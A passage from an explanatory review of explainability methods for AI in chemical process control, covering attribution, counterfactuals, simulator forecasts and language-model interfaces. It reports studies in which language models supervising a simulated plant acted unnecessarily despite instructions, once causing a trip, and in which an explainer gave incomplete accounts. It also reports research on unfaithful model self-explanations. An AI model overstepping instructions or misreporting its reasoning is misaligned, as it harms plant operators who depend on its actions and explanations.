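Integrated gradients avoid this by following the readings all the way from a baseline x′ to their present values x and adding up the gradients along the route:

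IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xⱼ da

For the temperature, this is the integral of 8 + 8a from 0 to 1, which is 12. For the pressure it is 8. The results match the Shapley values here but can differ with a more complicated network.

The two methods differ on the Tennessee Eastman process. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) applied both to a network that identifies faults from the plant's measurements. The methods agreed, however, on a disturbance in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, which the network recognised with 99% accuracy. Both gave the most weight to the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor, and the cooling-water valve.

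For a disturbance in the composition of one of the feeds, the network was again 99% accurate, but the explanations had little in common. Integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water temperature far above every other variable. SHAP ranked the compressor's power consumption first, though integrated gradients gave it almost no importance. Depending on the explanation, an operator would look at the reactor or the compressor, although the actual cause was in the feed.

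Gravanis and colleagues tentatively prefer SHAP in such cases because the variables it picked had moved further from normal. That is a reasonable test of which list is more useful for finding a fault, but it doesn't show which list better reflects what the network relied on. If the network did use the cooling water to detect the fault, integrated gradients described the network more accurately, even though that is an odd way to detect a feed problem.

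Even when the methods agree, their explanations may not show the operator what to do. The same three reactor variables stood out across the faults that directly affect the reactor, because the control system responds to most of these faults by changing the cooling. A sticking valve and warm cooling water can therefore produce similar explanations, although only the valve needs a mechanic. Here the operator learns more from the name of the fault, which the network had already supplied, than from the explanation.

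### Explaining a compressed-air controller

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, explained a control policy, whereas the Tennessee Eastman network only diagnoses faults. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulation of a tool factory's compressed-air system, with three 30-kilowatt compressors. On the recorded demand of one representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower. They did not compare the two over a longer period.

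They began with the easiest test to understand, holding the pressure fixed and varying the forecast demand for air to see how the policy responded. It generally specified more compressed air as demand rose, with sudden steps where another compressor would start. An operator could follow a graph of these results without knowing anything about neural networks, and would notice if the line fell where it should rise.

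Next they computed gradients for 800 random states and SHAP values for 120. Both methods ranked pressure as the most important input, usually followed by the demand forecast for the next five seconds. In one version with three compressors and a longer forecast, SHAP ranked the current level of one compressor above that forecast, while the gradients ranked it below. In individual decisions, low pressure raised the output and low expected demand lowered it, as an engineer would hope.

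Bezold and colleagues stopped training one policy after only five rounds, before it had learned to control anything. SHAP still produced a tidy chart, this time with one compressor's level at the top. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only if the policy is already competent. An engineer who knows that pressure should rank first can take the strange ranking as a warning, but a new operator would not recognize it as wrong.

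The charts also don't answer some questions an operator might ask. Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to the total output of all the compressors, so the shares do not explain why the policy starts, for example, the second compressor instead of the third.

### What attribution leaves out

An attribution shows which readings influenced the network's recommendation, but not whether the recommended action is safe. In the cooling-water example, "temperature +12, pressure +8" would look the same whether 70% was the ideal setting or would leave another condenser short of water. The shares are calculated from the network's output and contain no information about what happens after the action is taken.

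Attribution can still help the operator catch errors caused by bad instrument readings. If the advice depends heavily on one thermometer, the operator knows which instrument to check. In the earlier start-up example, the operator's check had to stop roughly 69% of wrong advice to be worthwhile. Suppose that with attribution the operator catches every error caused by a bad reading, but accepts 95% of all other advice, right or wrong. The check is then worthwhile only if bad readings cause at least about two thirds of the wrong advice. They probably cause less than that in a plant with well-maintained instruments and an imperfect network.

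Sensors whose readings rise and fall together cause a further problem. Suppose the column has two thermometers on the same tray and the network uses their average. The two thermometers now split the temperature's 12 points into 6 and 6, and the pressure, with 8, moves to the top of the list, although the advice and the physics are the same. A designer can avoid this by grouping related sensors, but has to know which ones belong together.

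The software may also credit a sensor that the network ignores. Suppose another network uses only the first of two thermometers with identical readings, and that reading raises its output by 12. If the software fills in missing readings independently, the first thermometer gets all 12 points. If it estimates each missing reading from the other thermometer, each gets 6, because either reading is enough to predict the output. Both methods produce legitimate Shapley values, but the second might lead an operator to check a thermometer that had no effect on the advice.

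Filling in readings independently can create combinations that never occur. For example, the boiling temperature in the column rises with pressure, so a cold column at high pressure is not a normal state. The network was probably not trained on such a state, so its output there could be almost anything, but that output still goes into the average.

### Counterfactuals and "why not" questions

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the recommendation to change. To find one, the software looks for imagined readings x′ as close as possible to the real readings x that would produce a different output y′:

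minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

The distance d usually adjusts for the units, so that one bar doesn't count the same as one degree.

Suppose the operator wants to know when the cooling-water network would recommend 60% instead of 70%. If only the temperature may change, the answer is 83 °C. This answer is easier to use than a list of shares because it shows the operator how close the decision was. But a boiling column can't be at 83 °C and still at 1.3 bar unless its composition changes too. If temperature and pressure fall together, the recommendation reaches 60% at about 85 °C and 1.18 bar.

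Bhakte and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Counterfactual Explanations to Support Digitalized Plant Operations*, choose counterfactuals from past data, so every example describes a state that the plant, or at least its simulator, has been in. They first use integrated gradients to select a few important variables, then show the operator the current readings beside similar past cases with the same diagnosis and cases from the next most likely diagnoses.

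The method was tested on a simulated reactor whose coolant was gradually getting colder. The network classed the first five samples after the fault as normal. It then assigned probabilities of 42% to catalyst deactivation, 34% to the real fault and 24% to normal operation. An operator who saw only the top diagnosis would have been misled. The plotted cases showed that the current readings lay close to the boundaries between the three classes, which was a good reason to wait or to check the coolant. The network reached the right diagnosis after a delay of 11 samples.

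Later in the same run, the method could answer a contrastive question (why the program chose one answer over another). The operator might ask why the fault was not catalyst deactivation, since the concentration in the reactor would fit that fault. The answer was that the reactor and coolant temperatures had fallen too far for catalyst deactivation. An engineer would argue in much the same way, and the operator can check both temperatures.

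The method is weaker as a guide to action. While the diagnosis was still uncertain, the method suggested that returning to normal would require raising the two temperatures to particular values. But the falling coolant temperature was the fault itself, so this amounts to advice that the coolant should be warmer. It doesn't identify a valve to move or show whether the reactor would pass through a dangerous state on the way back to normal.

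Bhakte and Srinivasan also suggest that if the plant can't return to its original steady state, the operator could aim for the nearest alternative in the data. But two states can have similar readings and no safe route between them. If the plant is in a situation it has never been in before, even the nearest past case may be too different to help. Bhakte and Srinivasan did not test the explanations with operators. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are still under-represented in research on reinforcement learning.

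Some trained programs learn to estimate the total future reward of each option, which allows a more direct answer to a "why not" question about an action. Researchers can split that estimate into parts. Suppose the cooling-water program rates a 70% opening 3 points above a 60% opening, with 5 points added for keeping the pressure down and 2 subtracted for the extra pumping. An operator who asks "why not 60%?" can then see why the program chose 70%, and may object that it gives too little weight to the extra pumping. But the 5 points are a trained network's estimate, and the operator can't tell from the screen whether the pressure would really behave that way.

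## Can a simulated forecast take the place of a reason?

A dynamic simulator can show the operator the predicted pressure, temperature and purity for the next hour if the cooling-water valve is opened to 70%, with the limits drawn in. The operator then judges whether that outcome is acceptable, instead of being given an argument for the 70% setting. If the operator asks "why not 60%?", the simulator can run that too.

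A forecast can also reveal side effects that a chain of rules misses. One of the planner's procedures for a blackout at a nuclear plant would have let the water covering the fuel boil away, although every reason given for it was correct. A simulator that computes the water level would show the level falling.

### Three agents and one simulator

The group at NEC and AIST that had earlier derived procedures from written rules built a system of this kind for the methanol column. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Sim-to-real transfer in reinforcement learning-based, non-steady-state control*, designed it to cope with differences between the simulator on which a program trains and the plant it has to run. Three agents, each a program trained by reinforcement learning, share the work:

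1. The first agent fits the simulator to the live plant. The simulator receives the same settings as the column. Every five minutes, the agent adjusts quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the heat escaping from the top and bottom of the column, until the simulated temperatures match the real ones.
2. The operator enters a target, such as a new methanol purity. Starting from the fitted state, the second agent plans a series of set points, using the simulator to predict how the column will respond.
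3. Once the operation begins, the third agent compares the measurements with the forecast and changes the planned set points to bring the column back towards it.

The first agent's reward is

−(α₁|s₁ − m₁| + α₂|s₂ − m₂| + …)

where sᵢ is the simulated value for sensor i, mᵢ is the measured value and αᵢ is the weight given to that sensor. A perfect match earns zero and anything else earns less. Reinforcement learning suits this task because a change in heat loss takes time to reach the thermometers, so a good adjustment may pay off only several readings later.

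Kubosawa and colleagues also had the first agent estimate the purity of the feed, which the plant's staff otherwise learn only from laboratory samples. On a day of real operation excluded from the training data, the estimates were generally within 2% of the laboratory values from the third sample onwards. Before that they swung widely, because the agent starts without information about the state inside the column. These early errors came when the column had just started up, which is when an operator would most want a good forecast.

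### Trials on a column and a boiler

In the first rain experiment at Mitsui Chemicals' training centre, the estimated heat loss began to change significantly about five minutes after the spray cooled the column. The agent worked in five-minute steps, so it could hardly have reacted sooner. The system then completed the planned purity change with corrections.

The third agent did less well in a follow-up that Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka presented in 2023, *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators*. They sprayed the real column for 40 minutes, estimated the resulting heat loss and tested the trained agent against the same loss in the simulator. The agent reacted slowly and relied more on cutting the reflux than on adding steam. The temperatures eventually recovered and the methanol stayed pure enough, but the water leaving the bottom was out of specification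 for a long time.

The real column was run with model predictive control (MPC) instead. MPC predicted 60 minutes ahead, recalculated every minute and relied more on adding steam. The water went only slightly out of specification. This suggests that recalculating during a disturbance works better than relying on earlier training, but the comparison is imperfect because one method ran in the simulator and the other on the plant.

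Mitsui Chemicals also reported a 40% cut in the time needed to increase the production rate, achieved in fiscal 2020 in the work at the training plant. The figure comes from *スマート保安の取り組みについて* (2023), the company's slides on plant safety for a council at Japan's industry ministry, which give no baseline or number of runs. In a separate study of a change in production rate, Kubosawa and colleagues roughly halved both the time and the use of steam and other utilities, compared with moving the set points steadily from old values to new. A skilled operator might also do better than this steady change. Mitsui Chemicals listed cost as the remaining problem, since the benefits had to justify installing the system.

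The largest trial was the start-up of a boiler that supplies steam and electricity to the whole Osaka works. The other plants on the site can't restart after maintenance until the boiler is running. Heating it too quickly can damage equipment and endanger people, so its temperature and pressure must not rise faster than a set rate. Mitsui Chemicals' *大規模ボイラープラントで AI による運転支援に成功* (2024), a press release issued with NEC, AIST and the simulator company Omega Simulation, announces that AI guidance raised the boiler's pressure as well as a skilled operator would. The evidence is a chart comparing the operator's pressure curve with the guidance's, without numbers on either axis.

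During the Osaka start-up, the system kept updating its planned actions and its forecast. The companies state that people can confirm an operation is safe by looking at the forecast. They also say the AI can present the grounds for its advice, but the forecast is the only safety check they describe. A boiler suits this approach fairly well, because an operator can quickly compare a predicted rise in pressure with a known limit.

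Little public evidence has appeared since. AIST's *人工知能とシミュレーション技術の融合*, a summary of work from April 2025 to March 2026, reports control of a large, high-energy chemical plant with efficiency comparable to a skilled person's, but again gives no figures.

The researchers and companies measured temperatures, purities, pressures and times. They report no test of whether operators understood the forecasts, trusted them or could use them to spot a bad plan. The guidance did well to match a skilled operator's pressure curve, but a person following it would have got the same result without looking at the forecast.

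### When the plant departs from the forecast

The operator can soon check a forecast against what the plant does, which is not possible with most explanations. In this invented example, the operator of the methanol column has raised the steam flow by 3%, and earlier forecasts of the bottom temperature had errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C.

| Minutes after the change | Forecast | Measured | Gap |
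|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.2 °C | 98.1 °C | −0.1 °C |
| 10 | 98.6 °C | 98.4 °C | −0.2 °C |
| 15 | 99.0 °C | 98.4 °C | −0.6 °C |
| 20 | 99.3 °C | 98.3 °C | −1.0 °C |

The first two gaps are unremarkable. The third is three standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance only about once in 370 readings if the errors follow a bell curve. By 20 minutes the temperature is falling when it should be rising, and the operator has good reason to stop following the plan.

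A gap between the forecast and the plant's actual behavior does not show what is wrong. Rain could be cooling the column, the steam valve could be sticking, or the simulator could be wrong about how the column responds. The operator can check for rain by looking out of the window.

An alert set at three standard deviations would also produce false alarms. The column's six thermometers, each read every five minutes, give 1,728 readings a day, and four or five of these would exceed the threshold by chance. Waiting for two large gaps in a row would prevent many of these false alarms but delay the warning by another five minutes.

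The warning comes after the operator has acted, so it works best when the first step is small and reversible. If 3% more steam should raise the temperature by 1.2 °C, the operator could first try 1% more, which should raise it by about 0.4 °C, just enough to distinguish from ordinary error.

The three-agent system can also make gaps between forecast and measurement harder to see. When the column runs cold, the third agent adds steam and the temperature returns to the forecast, even though the valve may still be sticking. The evidence is then in the steam set point, which the controller has raised by 9% instead of the planned 3%. A screen that compares only forecast and measured temperatures would show no problem, so it needs to show the planned and actual set points as well.

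The first agent keeps refitting the simulator, so the simulated present nearly always matches the real one. That match is not evidence that the simulator can predict anything. A fairer test is to plot what the program predicted an hour ago for the present alongside the current thermometer readings.

A simulation can fit the plant's data well and still attribute them to the wrong cause. Suppose the steam meter shows 1,000 kW of heat entering the column, of which 50 kW normally escapes to the air, but the temperatures imply that the column is keeping only 920 kW. Rain may have raised the loss to 80 kW, or the meter may be reading high and only 970 kW is going in. Both explanations fit the data exactly. If the operator now doubles the metered heat to 2,000 kW, the column will keep 1,920 kW under the first explanation but 1,890 kW under the second, assuming the meter's error grows in proportion.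 An agent that can adjust only the heat loss will choose the first explanation whether or not it is raining, and its forecast will be 30 kW too high if the meter is at fault.

The sensor weights also need care. Kubosawa and colleagues offer a way to set them automatically during training, giving less weight to sensors whose readings are hard to match in simulation. This speeds up training and limits the harm from a faulty instrument. But thermometers in the middle of the column are among the hardest to match, and in the 2023 rain simulation, a middle temperature was the first to fall. A warning display that used the same weights would give less weight to the earliest sign of trouble.

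### Forecasts from the simulator that trained the policy

A more basic objection is that the forecast and the advice may share the same mistake. The second agent learned its plans by earning rewards in a simulator. If the same simulator produces the forecast, the plan will look good. Their agreement shows the operator that the agent trained well, but not that the simulator represents the plant accurately.

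Searching for the best plan makes this worse, because it favours plans that the simulator is too optimistic about. Suppose 100 different start-up plans would each take exactly 60 minutes on the real plant, and the simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The operator will see a forecast of about 47 minutes for the plan that looks fastest, but it will take 60. Errors for similar plans are usually related, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

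The forecast is still a useful check on the policy. In the 2023 test, the trained agent kept the water out of specification even in the simulator, so a forecast that included the rain would have shown the poor response before anyone tried it on the column. But if the simulator had underestimated how much the rain cools the column, the forecast would not have revealed that error.

How useful the forecast is therefore depends on whether wrong advice comes from the policy or the simulator. In the earlier start-up example, the operator's check was good enough only if it let through at most about 31% of wrong advice. A forecast that exposes all of the policy's mistakes but makes 95% of the simulator's mistakes look fine meets that limit only if the simulator causes less than about a third of the wrong advice. Nobody has published the simulator's share of wrong advice for a working plant.

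Adding more models does not help if they all derive from the same one. The MPC program in the 2023 trial needs to calculate how a small change in each action affects the outcome. Commercial simulators generally can't provide this, so Kubosawa and colleagues trained a neural network to copy the simulator. The Osaka system used a replica of this kind alongside the trained AI and the online simulator. If all three agree, the copying and training went well, but all three could share an error from the original simulator. The copy may also have faults of its own. Kubosawa and colleagues warn that this type of network is considered unsuitable for sudden changes of operating mode, and start-ups can involve many of those.

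An independent check has to use something that did not go into the simulator or the fit. The laboratory samples of the feed provided such a check for the purity estimates. Engineers could also replay an old start-up, giving the simulator only the readings available at the beginning, and compare its forecast with what happened. A second simulator helps if different people built it from different assumptions.

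According to Control Global, engineers at Yokkaichi checked the trained program against plant data and their own knowledge of the process before operators tried its advice on the live butadiene column. If the program's behaviour was hard to explain, the engineers sent it back for more training. This check can catch a plan that does very well in the simulator but makes no sense to people who know the column. However, an error that neither the engineers nor the old data reveal will show up only on the live plant.

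### Showing how uncertain the forecast is

A forecast drawn as a single line looks equally certain whether the program had data on a thousand similar situations or none. One alternative is to add a band that should contain the real value, say, 95% of the time. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) developed such a forecast for leaks while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel, in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*.

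Hydrogen becomes flammable at a concentration of 4% in air, and an independent system shuts down the refuelling at that level. Shutdowns are costly, so the forecast is meant to let operators slow the flow or start ventilation earlier. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range as well as a best estimate, then predicts the concentration at each point in the space, which would take a detailed fluid simulation hours.

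Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the system on 22 real and 10 simulated releases in a channel 5.8 metres long. One version of the forecast had narrow bands that often missed the measured concentration, especially for large leaks. Another had wider bands and was slightly more accurate on average in the final test. They chose the version with wider bands, arguing that an operator will trust a narrow band even when it is wrong, while a wider one that reflects the forecast's uncertainty encourages caution.

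The chosen 95% bands contained 99.0% of the readings, so they were wider than they needed to be. They averaged 12.8 percentage points. A band of that width centred on 8% would run from 1.6% to 14.4%, which is from well below the flammable limit of 4% to more than three times that limit. Even the 50% bands averaged 4.4 points, wider than the whole range between clean air and flammable gas. Flehmig and colleagues consider the bands informative relative to the concentrations they measured, which reached about 31%, but the bands are much less informative for an operator deciding whether a leak will cross 4%.

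Displaying the chance of crossing the limit would be more useful than displaying the band. If, in a hypothetical case, slowing the refuelling costs $500 and prevents a $20,000 shutdown, it saves money on average whenever that chance exceeds 2.5%. Even a very uncertain forecast can be enough for such a decision. But if the chance is above 2.5% for nearly every leak, the operator could slow down whenever a sensor detects hydrogen and would not need the forecast.

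The system is weakest on the largest leaks. The data contained few of them, and the networks severely underestimated leaks above one gram a second, so the predicted concentrations are too low when the danger is greatest. The system also keeps its first estimate of the leak for the rest of the event. If the leak grew after ten seconds, the measured concentrations would rise above the forecast, and an operator watching for that gap might notice the growth before the program detected it.

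Flehmig and colleagues did not test the display with operators, but they suggest that operators should ideally help develop the system, so that they get a feel for how it works. Otherwise, operators would need training in reading the bands, or a flag that marks a forecast as unreliable. The paper also suggests that operators trigger a precaution instead of waiting when the uncertainty is high.

That last rule is easy to follow when the precaution causes little disruption and an automatic shutdown stands behind it. It is harder to follow halfway through a boiler start-up, when the other plants on the site are waiting for steam and it may not be obvious whether carrying on, holding or shutting down is the cautious choice. The operator would then need a forecast for each option.

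Operators also need to know what a band leaves out. An engineer could make a band for the methanol column by running the simulator many times with slightly different heat losses and feed purities. That band would cover uncertainty about those quantities but not mistakes in the simulator's physics. A band based on the errors of past forecasts would include such mistakes, if the plant keeps those forecasts and behaves as it did before. A plant could collect enough errors for hourly adjustments in a few weeks, but a boiler that starts once a year would produce only ten errors in a decade.

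## What do language models add, and can their explanations be trusted?

An operator in the middle of a start-up may not know which forecast to request or how to read a chart of feature attributions. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, lets the operator ask questions and get answers in ordinary words. It can also search manuals, describe and adjust a controller, or propose recovery steps itself. The harm an invented answer could do depends largely on which of these tasks the model is used for.

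### Turning a question into a calculation

A language model has the least room to invent when another program works out the answer. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, describe a system that answers questions about a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It divides the work among five agents, all of them OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with different instructions:

- The coordinator reads the question and picks a tool and its settings.
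- The explainer puts the tool's results into words.
- The coder writes a short program if the question needs one.
- The evaluator checks that the program does what the user asked.
- The debugger suggests repairs when it doesn't.

The only control task was a simulated set of four water tanks. Two pumps feed the tanks, the upper two drain into the lower two, and the controller has to hold the levels in the lower two. Correcting one level tends to disturb the other. The system can handle five kinds of question:

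| Example question | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Which reading influenced this action most? | Computes Shapley values |
| What is the controller trying to achieve? | Simulates the future and splits the reward by goal and time |
| What if we set pump 1 to 2.5 volts for a while? | Simulates that action |
| What if it acted more conservatively? | Simulates a smoothed version of the actions |
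| What if we used an on-off controller instead? | Writes that controller and simulates it |

For the "conservative" question, the language model has to turn the word into a number α, which the software uses in the formula

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − bₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the controller's original action at step t and bₜ is the smoothed one. With α = 0.3, a jump from 4 to 6 volts becomes 4.6, then 5.02, then 5.31. A request for more aggressive control gets an α above 1.

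Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions, ten times each. It chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few worked examples, and 96.6% without them. For the smallest model they tried, the figures were 88.7% and 85.0%. GPT-4.1 also extracted all the settings correctly. Most errors came from requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could answer.

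These figures measure whether a question reached the right tool, not whether the explainer described the result correctly. Kim and colleagues used examples to examine the descriptions. In one, the level in the first tank briefly moved the wrong way, and the user asked why the controller didn't do the opposite to prevent this. According to the paper, the simulation showed that the opposite action relieved the problem in the first tank but worsened it in the second and made control worse overall. A sample answer in the supplement leaves out the benefit and says the opposite action destabilises both levels. The advice not to do it is still right, but an operator who cared mostly about the first tank would have missed the trade-off.

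The researchers also corrected an error in their Shapley software after producing some of the charts. The main conclusions still held, but the explainer had already described the faulty results without flagging the error.

### Finding the right page of the manual

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a set of documents and adds the relevant passages to the language model's instructions. *AXIS*, a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow (Dutta, 2025), used this method to explain anomalies in data from a water-treatment test plant in Singapore. A neural network flags unusual readings, and attribution methods pick the component that seems most responsible. The system then retrieves documents about that component and descriptions of known cyberattack techniques. Finally, a language model describes the anomaly, its possible causes and consequences, and what to do.

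Dutta compared plain retrieval with a version that filters the documents by component and likely type of attack. The average scores on eight attacks, out of a possible 2, were:

| | Plain retrieval | Filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| What the component does | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Physical consequences | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Attack technique | 0.75 | 1.88 |

The plain version sometimes cited a technique under the wrong reference code. An invented code looks just like a real one, so a reader would have to look it up to notice the error. Six people with little or no experience of control systems rated the filtered version 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the plain one 3.5. The perfect score is a little worrying, because the filtered version was still weak on the physical consequences, which an operator would most need to know.

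For these eight attacks, Dutta chose cases in which the attribution had already found the right component. In a harder case, the attacker manipulated two chemical sensors to cause an overdose, but the attribution ranked a conductivity sensor elsewhere highest. The language model confidently described a minor conductivity disturbance and missed the attack. When Dutta gave it the three highest-ranked sensors instead of one, it correctly focused on the two manipulated sensors. Giving the model several candidates is therefore a simple safeguard, at least when the right ones are among them.

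The test cases were all attacks, and the system always retrieves attack techniques, so it might also explain an ordinary worn-out sensor as an attack. The manuals describe the plant, so they can help an operator understand why a high tank level is dangerous, but they contain nothing about why the neural network flagged it.

### Describing and adjusting a controller

In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues put a language model between an operator and a model predictive controller for a small physical laboratory device with two heaters and two temperature sensors. The operator types a request, and the language model translates it into new controller settings. The software shows these settings to the operator, who types "y" or "n" before anything changes.

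In one test, the operator asked for the first temperature to reach its set point faster and the second more slowly. The model changed the first time constant from 30 seconds to 5 and the second from 30 to 60. The controller's target curve closes about 63% of the gap to the set point in one time constant, so these changes were a sensible way to meet the request. The first temperature rose quickly but overshot by about 3 °C. When the operator asked for no overshoot, the model set both constants to 60 seconds, which prevented it, but also issued several commands that changed nothing.

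The most instructive request was to keep a temperature between 38 and 42 °C and a heater between 20 and 70%. The heater stayed within its limits, but the temperature briefly went above 42 °C. Although the operator had asked for both limits in the same sentence, this controller treats only the heater limits as absolute and applies a penalty when the temperature leaves its band.

Typing "y" to approve a command is weak protection against this kind of mistake. The system is meant for people who don't know the controller's settings, but they would need to know them to spot that one limit was soft. A warning that the temperature might exceed 42 °C would be more useful than the command itself.

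The operator can also ask how the controller performed. Software turns recent measurements into a log written in sentences, which the language model uses to answer. Pershing and colleagues found the answers accurate and useful, but did not measure their quality. The sample log entry gives a temperature, its set point and the state of the heater, but not the controller's forecast or the limits affecting its decision. If the operator asked why the heater came on early, a model with only this information would have to guess.

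Naagarajan and colleagues' greenhouse method avoids that by collecting shadow prices and a forecast of what would happen without the action before the language model writes anything. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) likewise combines a language-model interface with a separate method that explains the controller through if-then rules.

### Proposing the recovery steps

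When the language model proposes the recovery itself, a mistake could reach the valves, so researchers put other programs in between. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, use the following cycle:

1. Monitoring software detects the fault and identifies it.
2. A language model reads the relevant part of a database about the plant and chooses a state to aim for.
3. Another language-model agent chooses the pumps, valves or set points that would get there.
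4. A simulator tries the proposal with the fault present.
5. Fixed rules accept or reject the result, and a rejection goes back to the model with the reason.
6. If the model runs out of attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

Two small, inexpensive models were tested in simulation. On a mixing unit with five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. On a reactor with three kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When the mixing unit's main pump was failing, GPT-4o-mini selected all the right equipment but often switched on the failing pump as well. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck, it succeeded in only four of ten runs. The checks could only block its bad proposals from reaching the plant, and it never recovered from a rejection.

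The simulator can test a proposal only against faults that someone has already modelled, but unforeseen faults are one of the main reasons to use a language model instead of a table of rules. A companion paper, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), advises against using a language model where such a table already covers the problem. It also distinguishes checking a proposal against the plant's structure from simulating it. The structural check takes almost no computation and catches proposals that refer to a valve that doesn't exist. Simulation is slower but can catch a temperature target that the cooling system can't reach.

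*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) gave more capable models the harder job of supervising the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. The models could change set points, switch on prepared control loops, run approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. They acted without an operator's approval but had to name a cause with every decision, so the study shows how good their diagnoses were.

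Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at its high reasoning setting, kept the plant running in all 39 runs, including 15 in which basic control alone would have tripped it. But its first diagnosis was right in only 10 runs and its final one in 26, so an operator who took the good outcome as proof of the diagnosis would often have been wrong. The plant often kept running because many faults have the same remedy. In a separate test, switching on the loops that cut production near a limit kept the plant running through all five types of disturbance.

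Full conventional control and a nine-rule script also kept the plant running through all 39 runs, so the models were not needed for that either. The plant produced more under conventional control than under any of the models.

All the models also intervened unnecessarily. Across four model configurations, they acted in 40 of the 60 runs in which the right decision was to do nothing, despite instructions to show restraint and a perfect six-hour forecast of what would happen without any action. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 made five changes to a plant that would have recovered without help, and one of the vessels drained until the plant tripped.

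Only three of the 156 runs ended in a trip, but every action in those runs had passed the safety checks. The software simulated each action separately for six hours, while the problems behind the trips built up over 10 to 22 hours from the combined effect of several actions. The simulator also had the exact state of the plant and the disturbance affecting it, which a simulator at a real plant would not have.

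The information given to the model also affects its decisions. In an early version, the plant summary it received included the product's composition and target but not the difference between them. In one scenario, Claude took no action, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Adding the difference to the summary fixed the problem without any change to the model.

Some systems are meant to help people make such decisions instead. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to metallurgy in *LLM-Driven Human-AI Collaborative Decision Support System for Complex Industrial Processes*. Three of these researchers group this work with systems for planning and recovery, which work on a slower time scale than a controller that acts at every new measurement.

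### Using the language model only before training

Those three researchers also propose keeping the language model out of the running plant altogether. In Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes*, it reads the plant's documents once, before any training, and turns them into short relation cards. For the methanol column, a card might contain:

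| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Steam flow to the reboiler |
| Affects | Bottom temperature |
| Direction | Up |
| Delay | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Source | Operating manual, section 4.2 |

Engineers can compare each card with the passage it cites and correct or delete the card. The software then freezes the cards and uses them in training a reinforcement learning program. In operation, the trained network runs without the language model, so the model can't generate a new reason during an upset.

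Recent measurements can strengthen or weaken each relation through a number g, which lies between 0 and 2. With no recent evidence, g is 1. The program calculates the strength of an action a, after scaling it to a standard range, as

tanh(g × a)

where tanh is a function that levels off for large values. For an action of 0.5, the strength is 0.46 when g is 1, but only 0.20 when g is 0.4. The program can therefore allow for a column that is responding less than usual. But g can't reverse an effect, so if a card gives the wrong direction, someone has to find and correct it.

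Zong and colleagues hypothesize that correct cards help a program learn from limited data, but they report no performance results. They say it would count against the hypothesis if a program trained without the cards did equally well, or if shuffling the cards made no difference. The shuffling test would also matter for explanation, because if shuffled cards worked just as well, inspecting the cards would reveal little about how the program makes decisions.

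Even if the hypothesis is right, the cards would not explain the amount, which a neural network still chooses. The researchers also warn that g does not measure cause and effect, so a display would mislead operators if it presented g as the reason for an action.

### Why a convincing reason may be unfaithful

A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing likely text from its input. If another program computed the recommendation, the language model has only the information the software passes to it. Suppose a network recommends opening the cooling-water valve to 70% because of a high pressure reading, but the language model receives only the column's temperature and the recommendation. It might write that the valve should open because the column is hot. That explanation makes chemical sense, but the network recommended 70% because of the pressure reading.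 An operator who checked the thermometer would find it working and feel reassured, even if the pressure gauge was broken.

The problem remains when the language model made the recommendation itself. Asking it why produces more text, not a record of the computation behind the recommendation. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable. In its experiments, changing the wording around a task changed models' reports about their own state, although that state had not changed. This gives operators reason to be wary of a model's claims of confidence.

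There is also evidence that models' explanations contain information about how the models will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether one model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do on related questions. They helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, accuracy of 70% without explanations would rise to 80% with them, which is useful but would leave most of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

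Studies disagree on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how an input would have to change for their answer to change, then tested whether that edit changed the answer. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that very weak models explain themselves poorly, but saw no clear benefit from size beyond a modest level, and little from more reasoning. It also cites two 2025 studies with opposite results. Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness improves with size, while Matton and colleagues found that it gets worse. The tests measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement.

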